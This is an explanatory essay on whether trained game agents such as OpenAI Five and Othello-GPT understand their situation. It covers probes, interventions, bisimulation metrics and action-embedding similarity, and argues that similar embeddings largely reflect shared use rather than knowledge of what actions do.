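# Do trained game agents understand their situation? What learned similarities between actions and situations show

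## How a game agent represents situations and actions, and how this is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that it takes actions with good results more often. Games suit this method because they run fast on a computer and have unambiguous scores. Agents trained this way play Go, chess and the online team game Dota 2 at or above the level of human professionals.

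A game agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Between the input and the chosen action, the network computes long lists of other numbers. Researchers who compare these lists often find that actions with similar purposes have similar lists, and that the lists for moments a human player would describe in the same words form groups. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, is a well-known example.

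Researchers disagree over what the order shows. The agent may have learned facts about the game's world, such as who holds the flag or what a spell does, or training may only have sorted the agent's inputs by the reward they lead to, which can produce much the same order. Philosophers have their own accounts of what understanding would require, but the experiments address narrower questions about what information the network holds, where it came from, and whether the agent's behaviour depends on it.

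### Training by reward

At every step of a game, the agent receives an observation, which may be the pixels on a screen or a list of positions and health points. Its *policy*, here a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each available action. The agent draws an action from these probabilities and sometimes receives a reward, such as a point for a goal or 1 for a won match. At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so the agent plays randomly.

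A reward may come long after the action that earned it. Many agents therefore also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward the agent will collect from a given state. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the value of a state s under a policy π in the standard way:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

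Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number just below 1 that multiplies a future reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than a ten-thousandth. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it brings more reward than the value function predicted, and less likely if it brings less. Training can teach the agent what a flag is or that walls are solid only through the effect of flags and walls on reward.

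A *state* is one exact configuration of the game, including details such as exact health. A *situation* is a kind of state that a person can describe, such as "my team holds the flag", and it covers an enormous number of states.

In two-sided games, agents often train by *self-play*, playing against current or earlier copies of themselves. The opponent improves along with the agent, and no human games are needed. The agent practises on the positions that its own style of play produces, so it gets little experience of positions that two such players would rarely reach.

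A *model-based* agent has a component, learned or supplied, that predicts what its actions will do, and it can use this component to try out moves before making them. A *model-free* agent has no component built for this purpose. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark that the model-based case is not mysterious, because the designers decided where to put the model. The open question is about model-free agents, some of which seem to form internal representations of their surroundings anyway. They cite reports of map-like structures inside navigation agents.

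### Vectors and the angle between them

An *embedding* is a learned vector that represents one item in the network, such as an action, a character or a type of unit. Its values change during training and stay fixed afterward. A *hidden state* is the vector of activations that a recurrent network carries from one step of play to the next as its memory, and it changes at every step. An agent that sees only part of the map needs this memory because the current frame doesn't show where an enemy went ten seconds ago.

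The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, and they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have cosine 1.

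A cosine between two embeddings is meaningful only in comparison with the cosines of other pairs from the same network. Two random vectors of 512 numbers each typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.3 between two embeddings of that size would be a strong resemblance, though it would be a weak one in two dimensions. But trained vectors often share a common direction, which raises every cosine.

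In one common design, the network scores each action by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that action's embedding, and a higher score means a higher probability. When an action leads to reward, training moves its embedding towards the hidden state at that moment. Two actions that are rewarded at the same moments get similar updates, so their embeddings end up pointing in much the same direction, whatever each action does in the game. A high cosine between two actions is therefore expected from shared use alone.

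### Looks, use and consequences

"Similar" can mean at least three things here, and the dispute turns on which of them a network's vectors reflect.

States can *look alike*. Two frames a tenth of a second apart share nearly all their pixels, and a network that passes on part of its input will give them similar vectors even before training. Appearance is a poor guide to what matters, since two chess positions may differ by only one pawn even though one is won and the other lost.

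Two states can be similar because they are equally valuable or because the same action suits both, and two actions can be similar because they are used in the same situations. For example, a badly hurt player might drink a healing potion or run away. An agent may represent these two actions similarly, even though one restores health and the other changes the player's position.

Two states can also *have the same consequences*, meaning that each action leads to the same rewards and the same sort of future from either state. This sense is more demanding because it includes actions the agent would never choose.

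Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five rules for grouping states. The strictest preserves the one-step consequences of every action, and the most permissive preserves only the best action. In their small grid world, a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Only the horizontal position is needed to preserve the best action. But an agent that uses only that feature to plan in a new version of the world ends up with a suboptimal policy, because knowing which states share a best action in one world isn't enough to work out what to do in another.

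The exact form of sameness of consequences is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. As Ferns and colleagues object, this is too strict to be useful. Suppose one state leads to a rewarded state with a chance of 50% and another does so with a chance of 51%. Bisimulation calls them different, just as it would with chances of 0% and 100%. Their remedy is a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. With the reward term left unscaled, it reads:

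$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s',a)\big) \Big)$$

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(·|s, a) gives the probabilities of the states that may follow. W measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To turn one set into the other, probability has to move between states, and W is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance d(x, y) it moves. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. In the example just given, one percentage point of probability has to move between the rewarded state and its alternative, so the distance is small, as it should be, at γ × 0.01 times the distance between those two states.

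*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates, for this scaling, the metric's guarantee that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than their distance. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves bounds of the same kind for problems without a discount factor. States with similar consequences must therefore have similar values, but states with the same value may have nothing else in common.

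Three imaginary rooms show this. Each has two doors, and opening either one ends the game.

| | Reward, left door | Reward, right door | Value with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Room C | 1 | −5 | 1 |

Rooms A and B have equal value but opposite best actions. Their bisimulation distance is 1, because the left door earns 1 in one room and 0 in the other and nothing happens afterwards. A network that only had to output values could give both rooms the same vector, but one that has to choose a door must represent them differently. Rooms A and C have the same value and the same best action, but the distance between them is 5 because the right door is harmless in A and ruinous in C. A fully trained policy can still treat A and C as the same room without losing any reward.

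Whether it should treat them as one is debatable. The formula takes the maximum over every action, so the distance between two otherwise identical states can be large because of a blunder that no competent player would make. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) ties the metric to one policy, so the distance depends only on what happens under that policy. Under the best policy, the distance between rooms A and C is 0. The distance between rooms A and B is also 0, since good play earns 1 in each, and that seems wrong.

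*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) replaces the difference in reward with the difference between the best actions, now and in the states that follow. By this measure, rooms A and B are far apart again, and A and C coincide. The paper tests the measure on a jumping game in which a block must clear an obstacle. The right moment to jump depends on the distance to the obstacle, not on the height of the floor. The agents trained on 18 of the game's 286 layouts and were tested on the other 268. When the training layouts were spread widely and the training also randomised the look of the images, agents with the extra objective of grouping states by best action solved 87.0% of the unseen layouts, against 50.7% with randomised images alone and 41.4% with a reward-based bisimulation objective. Without the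 randomised images the gain was smaller (33.6% against 17.8% for standard regularisation), and it disappeared when the training layouts were bunched together. Grouping states by use can therefore help an agent cope with new layouts, but it still merges rooms A and C.

Some agents have vectors arranged by consequences because researchers trained them that way. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DBC, a method that trains a network to place states close together when their rewards and transitions are similar. This makes the agent more robust to distractions, though the vectors can collapse together or grow very large. *MICo* (2021) recommends bisimulation metrics as an extra objective on the grounds that they capture information that value functions leave out. An ordinary model-free game agent has no such objective, so any order by consequences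 in its vectors would have to be a by-product of learning to win.

### Maps, probes, edits and changed games

A quick way to look for structure in an agent's hidden states is to plot them in two dimensions. A hidden state may have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and *t-SNE*, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, represents each such vector as a dot on the plot. It first turns the distances between vectors into probabilities that two of them are neighbours, then moves the dots until the neighbourhoods on the plot match those probabilities as closely as it can. The researcher colours the dots by some fact about the game and looks for patches of one colour.

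These maps mislead in several ways. The method mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them carry little information. A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each dot should have, can change the picture a good deal, and at low values even pure noise forms clumps. Frames from the same stretch of play will sit together simply because they look alike. The researcher also chooses what the colours represent, and a patch that fits the label "our base is under attack" may fit "late in the match" just as well.

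A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train, after the agent has been trained, to read a chosen fact from the network's activations, such as whether the agent's team holds the flag. The probe has to be simple, often just a weighted sum, because a powerful probe could compute the fact itself. High accuracy on new games shows that the information is present in accessible form, but not that the agent uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that with enough dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out a simple aspect of the world that the rest of the network doesn't use.

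A successful probe also does not show that the network computed the information. If the score is on the screen, a probe will find it in the activations. A *raw-observation baseline* controls for this by training the same probe on the agent's input, and only the improvement over this baseline counts as evidence of such computation. A related check trains the probe on the activations of an untrained network with random weights.

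Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) make a comparison of this kind in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*. OpenVLA is a robot-control network with seven billion weights, trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, rather than a game agent. Reading the present scene out of the network would have been trivial because the scene is in the input, so they had probes predict how the scene's representation would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes with access to the network's intermediate activations did better than probes on the input embeddings at every time gap and on all four sets of tasks. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA encodes an internal world model, but there is a weaker explanation. The intermediate activations also carry information about the movement the network is about to command, and a probe could learn by itself that a leftward command goes with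 a leftward change in the scene. They also present the input-embedding baseline as establishing a causal link, which goes too far because comparing probes does not alter the network's behaviour.

Causal claims need an *intervention*. The researcher changes the activations so that a probe would now read a different fact, lets the network continue from there, and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted from the new fact. The prediction has to be specific because any crude change to a network's activations alters its behaviour, so a change in play after an edit proves little. The evidence is much stronger if the agent makes the move that would be right if the edited fact were true.

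Researchers can also test an agent by changing the game instead of the network. Any agent can learn *shortcuts*, cues that accompany the right action during training but aren't the reason it is right. In the jumping game, floor height can become a shortcut if the agent has seen only a few combinations of floor and obstacle. Researchers can then try a new combination, where floor height no longer indicates the right action. This test measures what the agent can do and requires no theory of its activations, but a failure is ambiguous. The agent may lack the relevant knowledge, or the changed image may have disrupted an earlier stage of processing, before the agent could use that knowledge.

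### When an internal representation counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg combine several of these tests into a definition. They think asking whether a network "understands" its input leads to confusion, and propose asking instead whether it contains a *world model*. In their minimal sense, a network has a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal activations to a correct, simplified description of the world. Good performance alone is not enough, because a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game.

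The bare definition includes trivial cases, so they add conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same description straight from the input. Word vectors fail this condition surprisingly often. Linear directions in them correspond to relations such as that between a country and its capital, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough versions of these directions without any training. For a game agent, the raw-observation baseline checks this condition.

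A world model is *emergent* if no function as simple as the probe that finds it could recover it from the network's output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent positivity, so finding it there is no surprise. Similarly, if a game agent has a value function, a probe that detects "my side is winning" in the activations just before the value estimate has found little more than the estimate itself.

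A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network puts out. The example that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and turned out to have a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. When the researchers held the neuron at zero during writing, the network produced negative text; when they held it at one, it produced positive text. The neuron does not settle which character comes next, so it is only a partial model, yet it steers one aspect of the output. (Later work has questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction.)

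Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that the conditions concern only states, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet all the conditions by correctly representing which room it is in, without representing what lies behind the doors. For a game agent, this covers at most half of the question, because an agent might track the position perfectly and still be unable to compute where a move leads.

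### Othello-GPT

The best-studied example of these methods is Othello-GPT, a small language model rather than a reinforcement learning agent. Othello is a board game on an 8×8 grid in which players trap a line of enemy discs between two of their own to flip the trapped discs to their colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of squares such as C4 or H6, which the model had to continue. It was not given the board, the rules or any reward for winning.

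After training, the model's top choice of move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this improvement. In one run, the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate in testing was still only 0.02%.

In the first tests, probes with one hidden layer read the state of a square (black, white or empty) with an error as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on an untrained network, but the error of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the labels the probes were trained to predict. The network codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its coding of a black disc switches with every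 move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reach 99.6% accuracy. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose different categories from the ones the network uses.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then edited the activations to change the probe's reading of one square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got about the same effect (0.10 errors) just by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. These results make a good case that the board representation is learned, emergent and causal. The network's input is a list of moves, and there is no simple way to work out from it whose disc is on each square. A list of legal next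 moves does not state this either. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven different language models trained on Othello all came to represent the board layout, so the finding is not limited to one architecture.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), drawing on earlier work, describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this happens more often as the game nears its end. They suggest that a crude rule is enough by then because the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal. A check such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may give the right answer without the full position. Li,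 Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT relies on a variety of "brittle heuristics" alongside its world model, and they take a model that fits only approximately as evidence for a partial explanation of the network's behaviour. However, the board representation still affects predictions late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 endgames, the predictions followed the altered board, with 0.112 errors on average.

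## Similar actions in OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves and never received a reward, OpenAI Five learned almost entirely from reward, in a much larger game. In 2019, three researchers found that the agent's embeddings for actions with similar functions had become more alike during training, and they took this as a sign of a growing understanding of the game. The similarity is real, but the way OpenAI Five picks its actions would produce much of it even if the network held no information about what the actions do.

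### The game and the agent

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which has its own spells and can buy items with gold. A team sees only the parts of the map near its units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that acts 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game. Five copies of one recurrent network control the five heroes. The copies share weights, but each has its own hidden state of 4,096 numbers. At every step they receive about 16,000 values that describe the game, such as positions, health, and the spells and items present, whose names are given as arbitrary labels. Hand-written rules control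 which items are bought and which spells are improved, so the network learns only when to use them. The agent could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

OpenAI Five trained by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It received 5 points of reward for a win and smaller rewards for gold, health and destroyed towers, and it lost 1 point when a hero died. By the end of training, the discount factor made a reward 14 minutes away count for 37% of an immediate one. On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that figure includes 3,140 games that were counted as wins because the human side abandoned them.

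At an average step, the agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. The number is this large because each action combines a *primary action*, such as moving, attacking, casting a particular spell or using a particular item, with details such as the target and the exact spot. In the games against OG, only 8.1 primary actions were available at a time on average. The similarity study concerns the embeddings of primary actions.

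### Eleven pairs of actions

OpenAI Five trained only against itself, yet it coped with human opponents and with changes to the game. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) supposed that it must therefore have learned some abstraction of the game's basic mechanics. To look for one, they listed things known to be similar in Dota 2, measured the cosine similarity of their embeddings in the final agent, and traced that similarity back through earlier versions.

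Their graph shows eleven pairs of actions. Five match an item with its own upgrade: Force Staff with Hurricane Pike, Medallion of Courage with Solar Crest, Shadow Blade with Silver Edge, Magic Stick with Magic Wand, and Orchid with Bloodthorn. Another pairs the game's two teleport items. Four match spells from different heroes, such as Gyrocopter's Call Down and Sniper's Shrapnel, which both bombard an area from a distance. The last pair, Radiance and Ring of Basilius, is odd. Radiance burns nearby enemies and the ring strengthens nearby allies, but both actions switch an item's effect on or off.

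At the start of training, all the pairs were equally dissimilar. The average cosine over all pairs of actions stayed near 0.03 throughout training. The cosines of the chosen pairs had clearly risen above the average after about 5,000 published versions of the network, and they levelled off near 30,000 versions. OpenAI published a version after every 32 updates of the weights, so 5,000 versions correspond to about 160,000 updates.

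The flat average rules out a drift of all the embeddings towards one common direction. The starting values are low, the action labels are arbitrary and the embeddings start out random, so the resemblance must have come from training and is learned in that sense.

The similarity also levelled off long before the agent stopped improving. The version numbers match those of Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch once the software was finished, so the curves probably come from Rerun. Berner and colleagues rate its skill on a scale where an agent with an 8.3-point lead wins about 80% of games. Rerun rose from 245 points at version 43,000 to 258 at version 54,000. The cosines for the chosen pairs had levelled off long before, so they don't reflect what the agent learned in that period.

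### Why training by reward brings actions together

A diagram of the network by OpenAI (2018) shows that OpenAI Five uses the common dot-product design to score primary actions, and the final version of the agent kept it. If q is a vector computed from the hidden state and e_a is the embedding of action a, then

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(q \cdot e_a)}{\sum_b \exp(q \cdot e_b)}$$

where the sum runs over the available actions. The hidden state affects the choice only through q, and two actions with the same embedding get the same score whatever q is. For embeddings that are merely close, the gap has a limit:

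$$|q \cdot e_a - q \cdot e_b| \le \|q\| \, \|e_a - e_b\|$$

Near-identical embeddings therefore get near-identical scores in every state of the game, so the agent cannot prefer one action in some situations and the other elsewhere. A cosine of 0.8 is much less restrictive. Two embeddings of length 1 with that cosine are 0.63 apart, so if q has length 10, their scores can differ by up to 6.3. One action could then be more than 500 times as likely as the other. At a cosine of 0.99, it could be at most about 4 times as likely.

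The same formula makes precise how shared use draws embeddings together. Let A be the amount by which the outcome beat the value function's prediction, and let η be a small step size. In the basic form of this kind of training, the embeddings change as follows after the agent takes action a:

$$\Delta e_a = \eta A\,(1-\pi(a))\,q, \qquad \Delta e_b = -\eta A\,\pi(b)\,q \quad \text{for every other available } b$$

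OpenAI Five's training method also limits the size of each change, and the rest of the network keeps changing too. Still, an embedding is roughly a running sum of the vectors q from moments when the action was available, with q added when the action did better than expected and subtracted when another action did. The action's effects enter this sum only through A, a single number.

Suppose q is (1, 0) when enemies stand close together and (0, 1) when the hero is in danger, and every success adds the same amount to an action's vector. If an area spell succeeded 90 times in the first situation and 10 times in the second, its vector ends up near (90, 10). Another hero's area spell, with 80 and 20 successes, ends up near (80, 20), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.99. A teleport home, with 5 and 95 successes, has a cosine of 0.16 with the first spell. None of the three vectors contains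 information about fire, missiles or teleportation.

In nine of the eleven pairs, the two actions are seldom or never available at the same time, because the spells belong to different heroes and an upgrade uses up the item it improves. This makes it easier for their embeddings to converge, since when one of two available actions succeeds, the update pushes the other's embedding in the opposite direction. All five copies of the network share one set of embeddings, so it can also group spells that belong to different heroes. In OpenAI's diagram, an embedding of the chosen action also helps select its target, which may bring together actions aimed at the same kinds of unit.

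### Does the resemblance show understanding?

Raiman and colleagues conclude that the rising similarities indicate "a growing understanding of how these components relate to one another". Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously call the evidence preliminary. They also trained decoders to predict future events from the agent's hidden state, which provides evidence that does not depend on the action embeddings.

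The list of pairs is weak evidence for the conclusion because the researchers chose the pairs for their similarity. A graph of pairs that people expect to be alike can show that the network also represents those pairs as similar, but it can't show how often the network represents unlike actions as similar. The average of 0.03 doesn't show this either. For example, an agent with 200 actions has 19,900 pairs of actions. If 2% of those pairs had a cosine of 0.6 and the rest averaged 0.018, the overall average would still be about 0.03. About 400 pairs would then be strongly similar, and eleven sensible ones would be little evidence about the others. A full list of each action's nearest neighbours would have shown how often unlike actions are represented as similar, but the paper does not give one.

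A more basic problem is that an action's embedding is so close to the network's output. If q varied equally in all directions over many games, the correlation between two actions' scores would be exactly the cosine of their embeddings. In a real network q varies more in some directions than others, so the match is only rough, but the cosine still largely measures whether the agent favours two actions in the same situations, which one could estimate by watching its action probabilities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for an *emergent* world model excludes information that is this easy to recover from the output.

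The chosen pairs also fail to separate similar use from similar consequences, since most of them are similar in both ways. Where the effects differ, similar use explains the result at least as well. Lion's Impale stuns the enemies it hits, while Death Prophet's Carrion Swarm only damages them. Necrophos's Death Pulse heals allies as well as hurting enemies, while Queen of Pain's Scream of Pain only hurts enemies. Death Prophet's Exorcism releases attacking spirits and Sven's God's Strength strengthens his own attacks, but a player would start either one at the beginning of a big fight. A better test would include pairs with similar effects but different uses, which should also be close if the embeddings encode effects.

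Raiman and colleagues did not intervene on the embeddings. They could have overwritten Shrapnel's embedding with Call Down's and checked whether the agent still played Sniper well. If it did, that would show that the agent can treat the two spells as interchangeable, but this is again evidence about how it uses them. Testing whether the agent represents a spell's effects would require changing an effect. If Scream of Pain suddenly healed enemies, an agent that tracked what its spells do might stop casting it within the same game, whereas an agent with only a trained habit would keep casting it until further training corrected the habit.

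The robustness that prompted the study is some evidence that the agent had learned more than a list of responses. Berner and colleagues report that after an update to Dota 2, the old policy usually played the new version well enough to adapt smoothly. But it adapted through further training, so this doesn't show that the agent could work out the effect of a changed rule by itself. They also mention that the agent handled the hero Earthshaker badly and had trouble with the geometry of his spell Fissure, which raises a long barrier across the ground. The problem may have been aiming, but an agent able to beat the world champions could evidently remain weak at a spell whose value depends on where it lands.

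### Action vectors from order alone

*The Natural Language of Actions* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2019) provides a good test of how much similarity between actions can arise without any information about their effects. Its method, Act2Vec, learns action embeddings from recorded behaviour. It uses the *skip-gram* method, which learns word vectors from the words that appear near each other in text. In the paper's experiments, the only input is the order of the actions, without game states or rewards.

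Every action a has a vector, and so does every context c, meaning the actions shortly before and after it. Training uses real pairs of action and context from the recordings, along with false pairs that combine an action with a randomly drawn context. The estimated probability that a pair is real depends on the dot product of the two vectors:

$$P(\text{real} \mid a,c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec a \cdot \vec c}}$$

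For each real pair, the method draws k false ones and adjusts the vectors to raise the probability of the real pair and lower those of the false ones. OpenAI Five's output step is similar: q takes the place of the context vector, the chosen action is the positive example, and the other available actions are the negative ones. The two differ mainly in that q summarises the game as well as earlier actions, and reward determines the size and direction of each update.

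The quantity that skip-gram training approximates is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,c) = \log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

PMI is zero when an action and a context occur together as often as chance predicts. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the moves in a set of recordings, a context surrounds 2% of moves, and the two coincide in 0.5%. Chance predicts 0.02%, so they coincide 25 times as often as expected, and their PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the dot products of skip-gram vectors approximate PMI minus a constant. Two actions with the same PMI for every context should therefore have about the same dot product with every context vector, so they end up with nearly the same vector.

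The first experiment used 70,000 human drawings of squares, each split into strokes of 12 types. The vectors fell into four regions, one for each direction of drawing. Corner strokes formed separate clusters near the matching directions, and the arrangement was symmetrical between clockwise and counterclockwise squares. Tennenholtz and Mannor then trained an agent to draw a square, rewarding it only at the end and representing its progress by summing the vectors of its earlier strokes. The agent did better with the Act2Vec vectors than with random vectors or plain labels.

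For navigation, Tennenholtz and Mannor recorded only 3,000 actions by a person steering through a two-dimensional maze, who could go forward, turn left or turn right. The method learned a vector for each sequence of two or three actions. The vectors clustered by how far the sequences moved forward and which way they turned, with left and right as mirror images. Tennenholtz and Mannor then used these vectors in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects good apples and avoids bad ones. Using two-action sequences raised the total reward by 20% over single actions. Three-action sequences helped only when the agent also used the clusters to decide what to try next.

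The largest experiment used more than a million human replays of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player commands one of three races. The replays contained over two billion actions of more than 500 kinds. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each race, with the actions common to all three in the middle, as expected, since a player with one race can't use the special actions of another. Within the Terran race, the vectors for constructing buildings, training units and doing research also formed separate groups, and smaller groups matched known strategies. The actions for the Ghost, a soldier, and for the Nuke were close together because players commonly use the two together.

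Ghost and Nuke are a useful example because they neither have similar effects nor substitute for each other. The Ghost is a soldier who guides the Nuke, a missile, to its target. The Dota 2 list contains mostly substitutes, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI Five also places actions together when they are only part of the same plan.

### What similar contexts guarantee

Tennenholtz and Mannor also offer a theoretical reason why actions with similar contexts should have similar outcomes. Their Lemma 1 takes the next state, s′, as the context. Given the present state s, the PMI becomes

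$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,s'\mid s) = \log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s)}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so two actions with equal values for every s′ lead to the same states with the same probabilities. With this choice of context, actions are similar when they have similar consequences.

The lemma considers a set K of actions whose PMI values differ by less than ε in every case. Take a policy π and alter it so that it spreads the probability it gives to K evenly over K's members. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any state then changes by at most

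$$\frac{6\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^4}\,\varepsilon$$

At γ = 0.99, the fraction is 5.94/10⁻⁸, or about 5.9 × 10⁸. The largest possible value of a state is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no change can exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only when ε is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and no estimate from recorded games could establish that ε is that small. At γ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.0002. With OpenAI Five's discount factor, it would be below 10⁻¹² if the rewards were on the same scale.

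The proof also has a gap. It drops the logarithm from the definition of PMI and concludes that each next state's probability differs by less than ε between two actions in K. A later step requires the *sum* of these differences over all next states to be less than ε, but with many possible states the sum could be far larger.

Putting the logarithm back repairs this. If the logarithms of two probabilities differ by less than ε, the probabilities differ by at most a fraction e^ε − 1 of either one. Since the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, the differences add up to at most e^ε − 1, which is practically ε when ε is small. After t steps, the two distributions over states can then differ by about tε in total, and adding up the discounted rewards gives a much better bound:

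$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\,\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

At γ = 0.99 this is 9,900 ε, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is about 0.01 or smaller. Actions whose effects agree to within a small fraction of a percent are interchangeable, so the idea behind the lemma is sound.

However, the lemma does not explain the clusters in the experiments. The experiments all used neighbouring actions as the context, because next-state contexts are hard to learn when there are many states. For neighbouring-action contexts, Tennenholtz and Mannor have only a weaker argument. If one action is more likely to be optimal than another and also has the higher PMI with a context, then it is more likely to appear with that context in optimal play. This argument describes how actions are used in optimal play and does not show whether two actions have the same effect.

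### What co-occurrence can carry

Act2Vec makes it hard to infer from sensible action clusters that an agent knows what its actions do. The method had access to neither states nor rewards, yet it produced groups that a human player recognises at once, so sensible groups in OpenAI Five could arise in a similar way. OpenAI Five may still know the effects of its actions, but its embeddings would probably look much the same if it didn't.

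However, co-occurrence in the recordings partly reflects the consequences of actions. A right turn cancels a left turn, so people heading for a goal rarely turn left and then immediately right. The navigation vectors have mirror symmetry because left and right turns have mirrored effects. Two actions with the same effects are equally good in every situation, so competent players have reason to use them in the same places. In the apple game, the information about consequences in these patterns of use was enough to raise an agent's reward in new surroundings.

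Actions with similar effects tend to be used in similar ways, but similar use has many other causes, so it doesn't establish that the effects are similar. The Act2Vec recordings also came from people who already knew what the actions did. OpenAI Five had no human games to copy when it chose its actions, so it had to learn good uses from how its actions affected reward. That is a greater achievement than organizing a record of other people's choices, and it suggests that effects shaped the embeddings. But neither researchers nor the rest of the network can necessarily recover those effects from the embeddings.

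### Actions the network has never used

A stricter test of action representations is to add an action after training. If a vector encodes what an action does, seeing the action once or twice should be enough to produce a useful vector. OpenAI Five's design rules this out because it stores a separate embedding for each action label, and a new label's embedding starts with no information about the action. When Berner and colleagues gave the network control of Buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game, it at first used Buyback worse than the hand-written rule had. The agent's overall skill dropped significantly as it adapted to games in which everyone misused Buyback. They got better results by introducing new actions in a small share of games and slowly raising that share.

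Recent work instead builds action vectors from observed changes. In *SCAR* (2026), one network infers an action vector from the observations before and after a change, and a second network uses that vector to predict what follows. Training on this prediction task makes the vector carry information about consequences, and nothing in OpenAI Five's output step has that effect. On video games and simulated robots, a predictive model performed better with these vectors than with the original action commands, and the vectors transferred better between tasks.

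*CLAW* (2026) tests such vectors by moving them between scenes. It extracts a sequence of actions from one video of a robot arm and applies it to the opening frame of another. By the fourth step, the arm closely followed the motion from the first video, while the objects moved differently, as they should have from their new starting positions. The vectors had separated the action from its original scene. *ShadowDancer* (2026) also tests actions from outside the training data. It uses player-made modifications to add a new character and a two-handed sword to a game, records them on one map, and replays the extracted actions on others. The generated video reproduced the character's gait and the swing of the sword. Both papers compare example clips rather than measuring success rates, and both systems generate video instead of playing to win.

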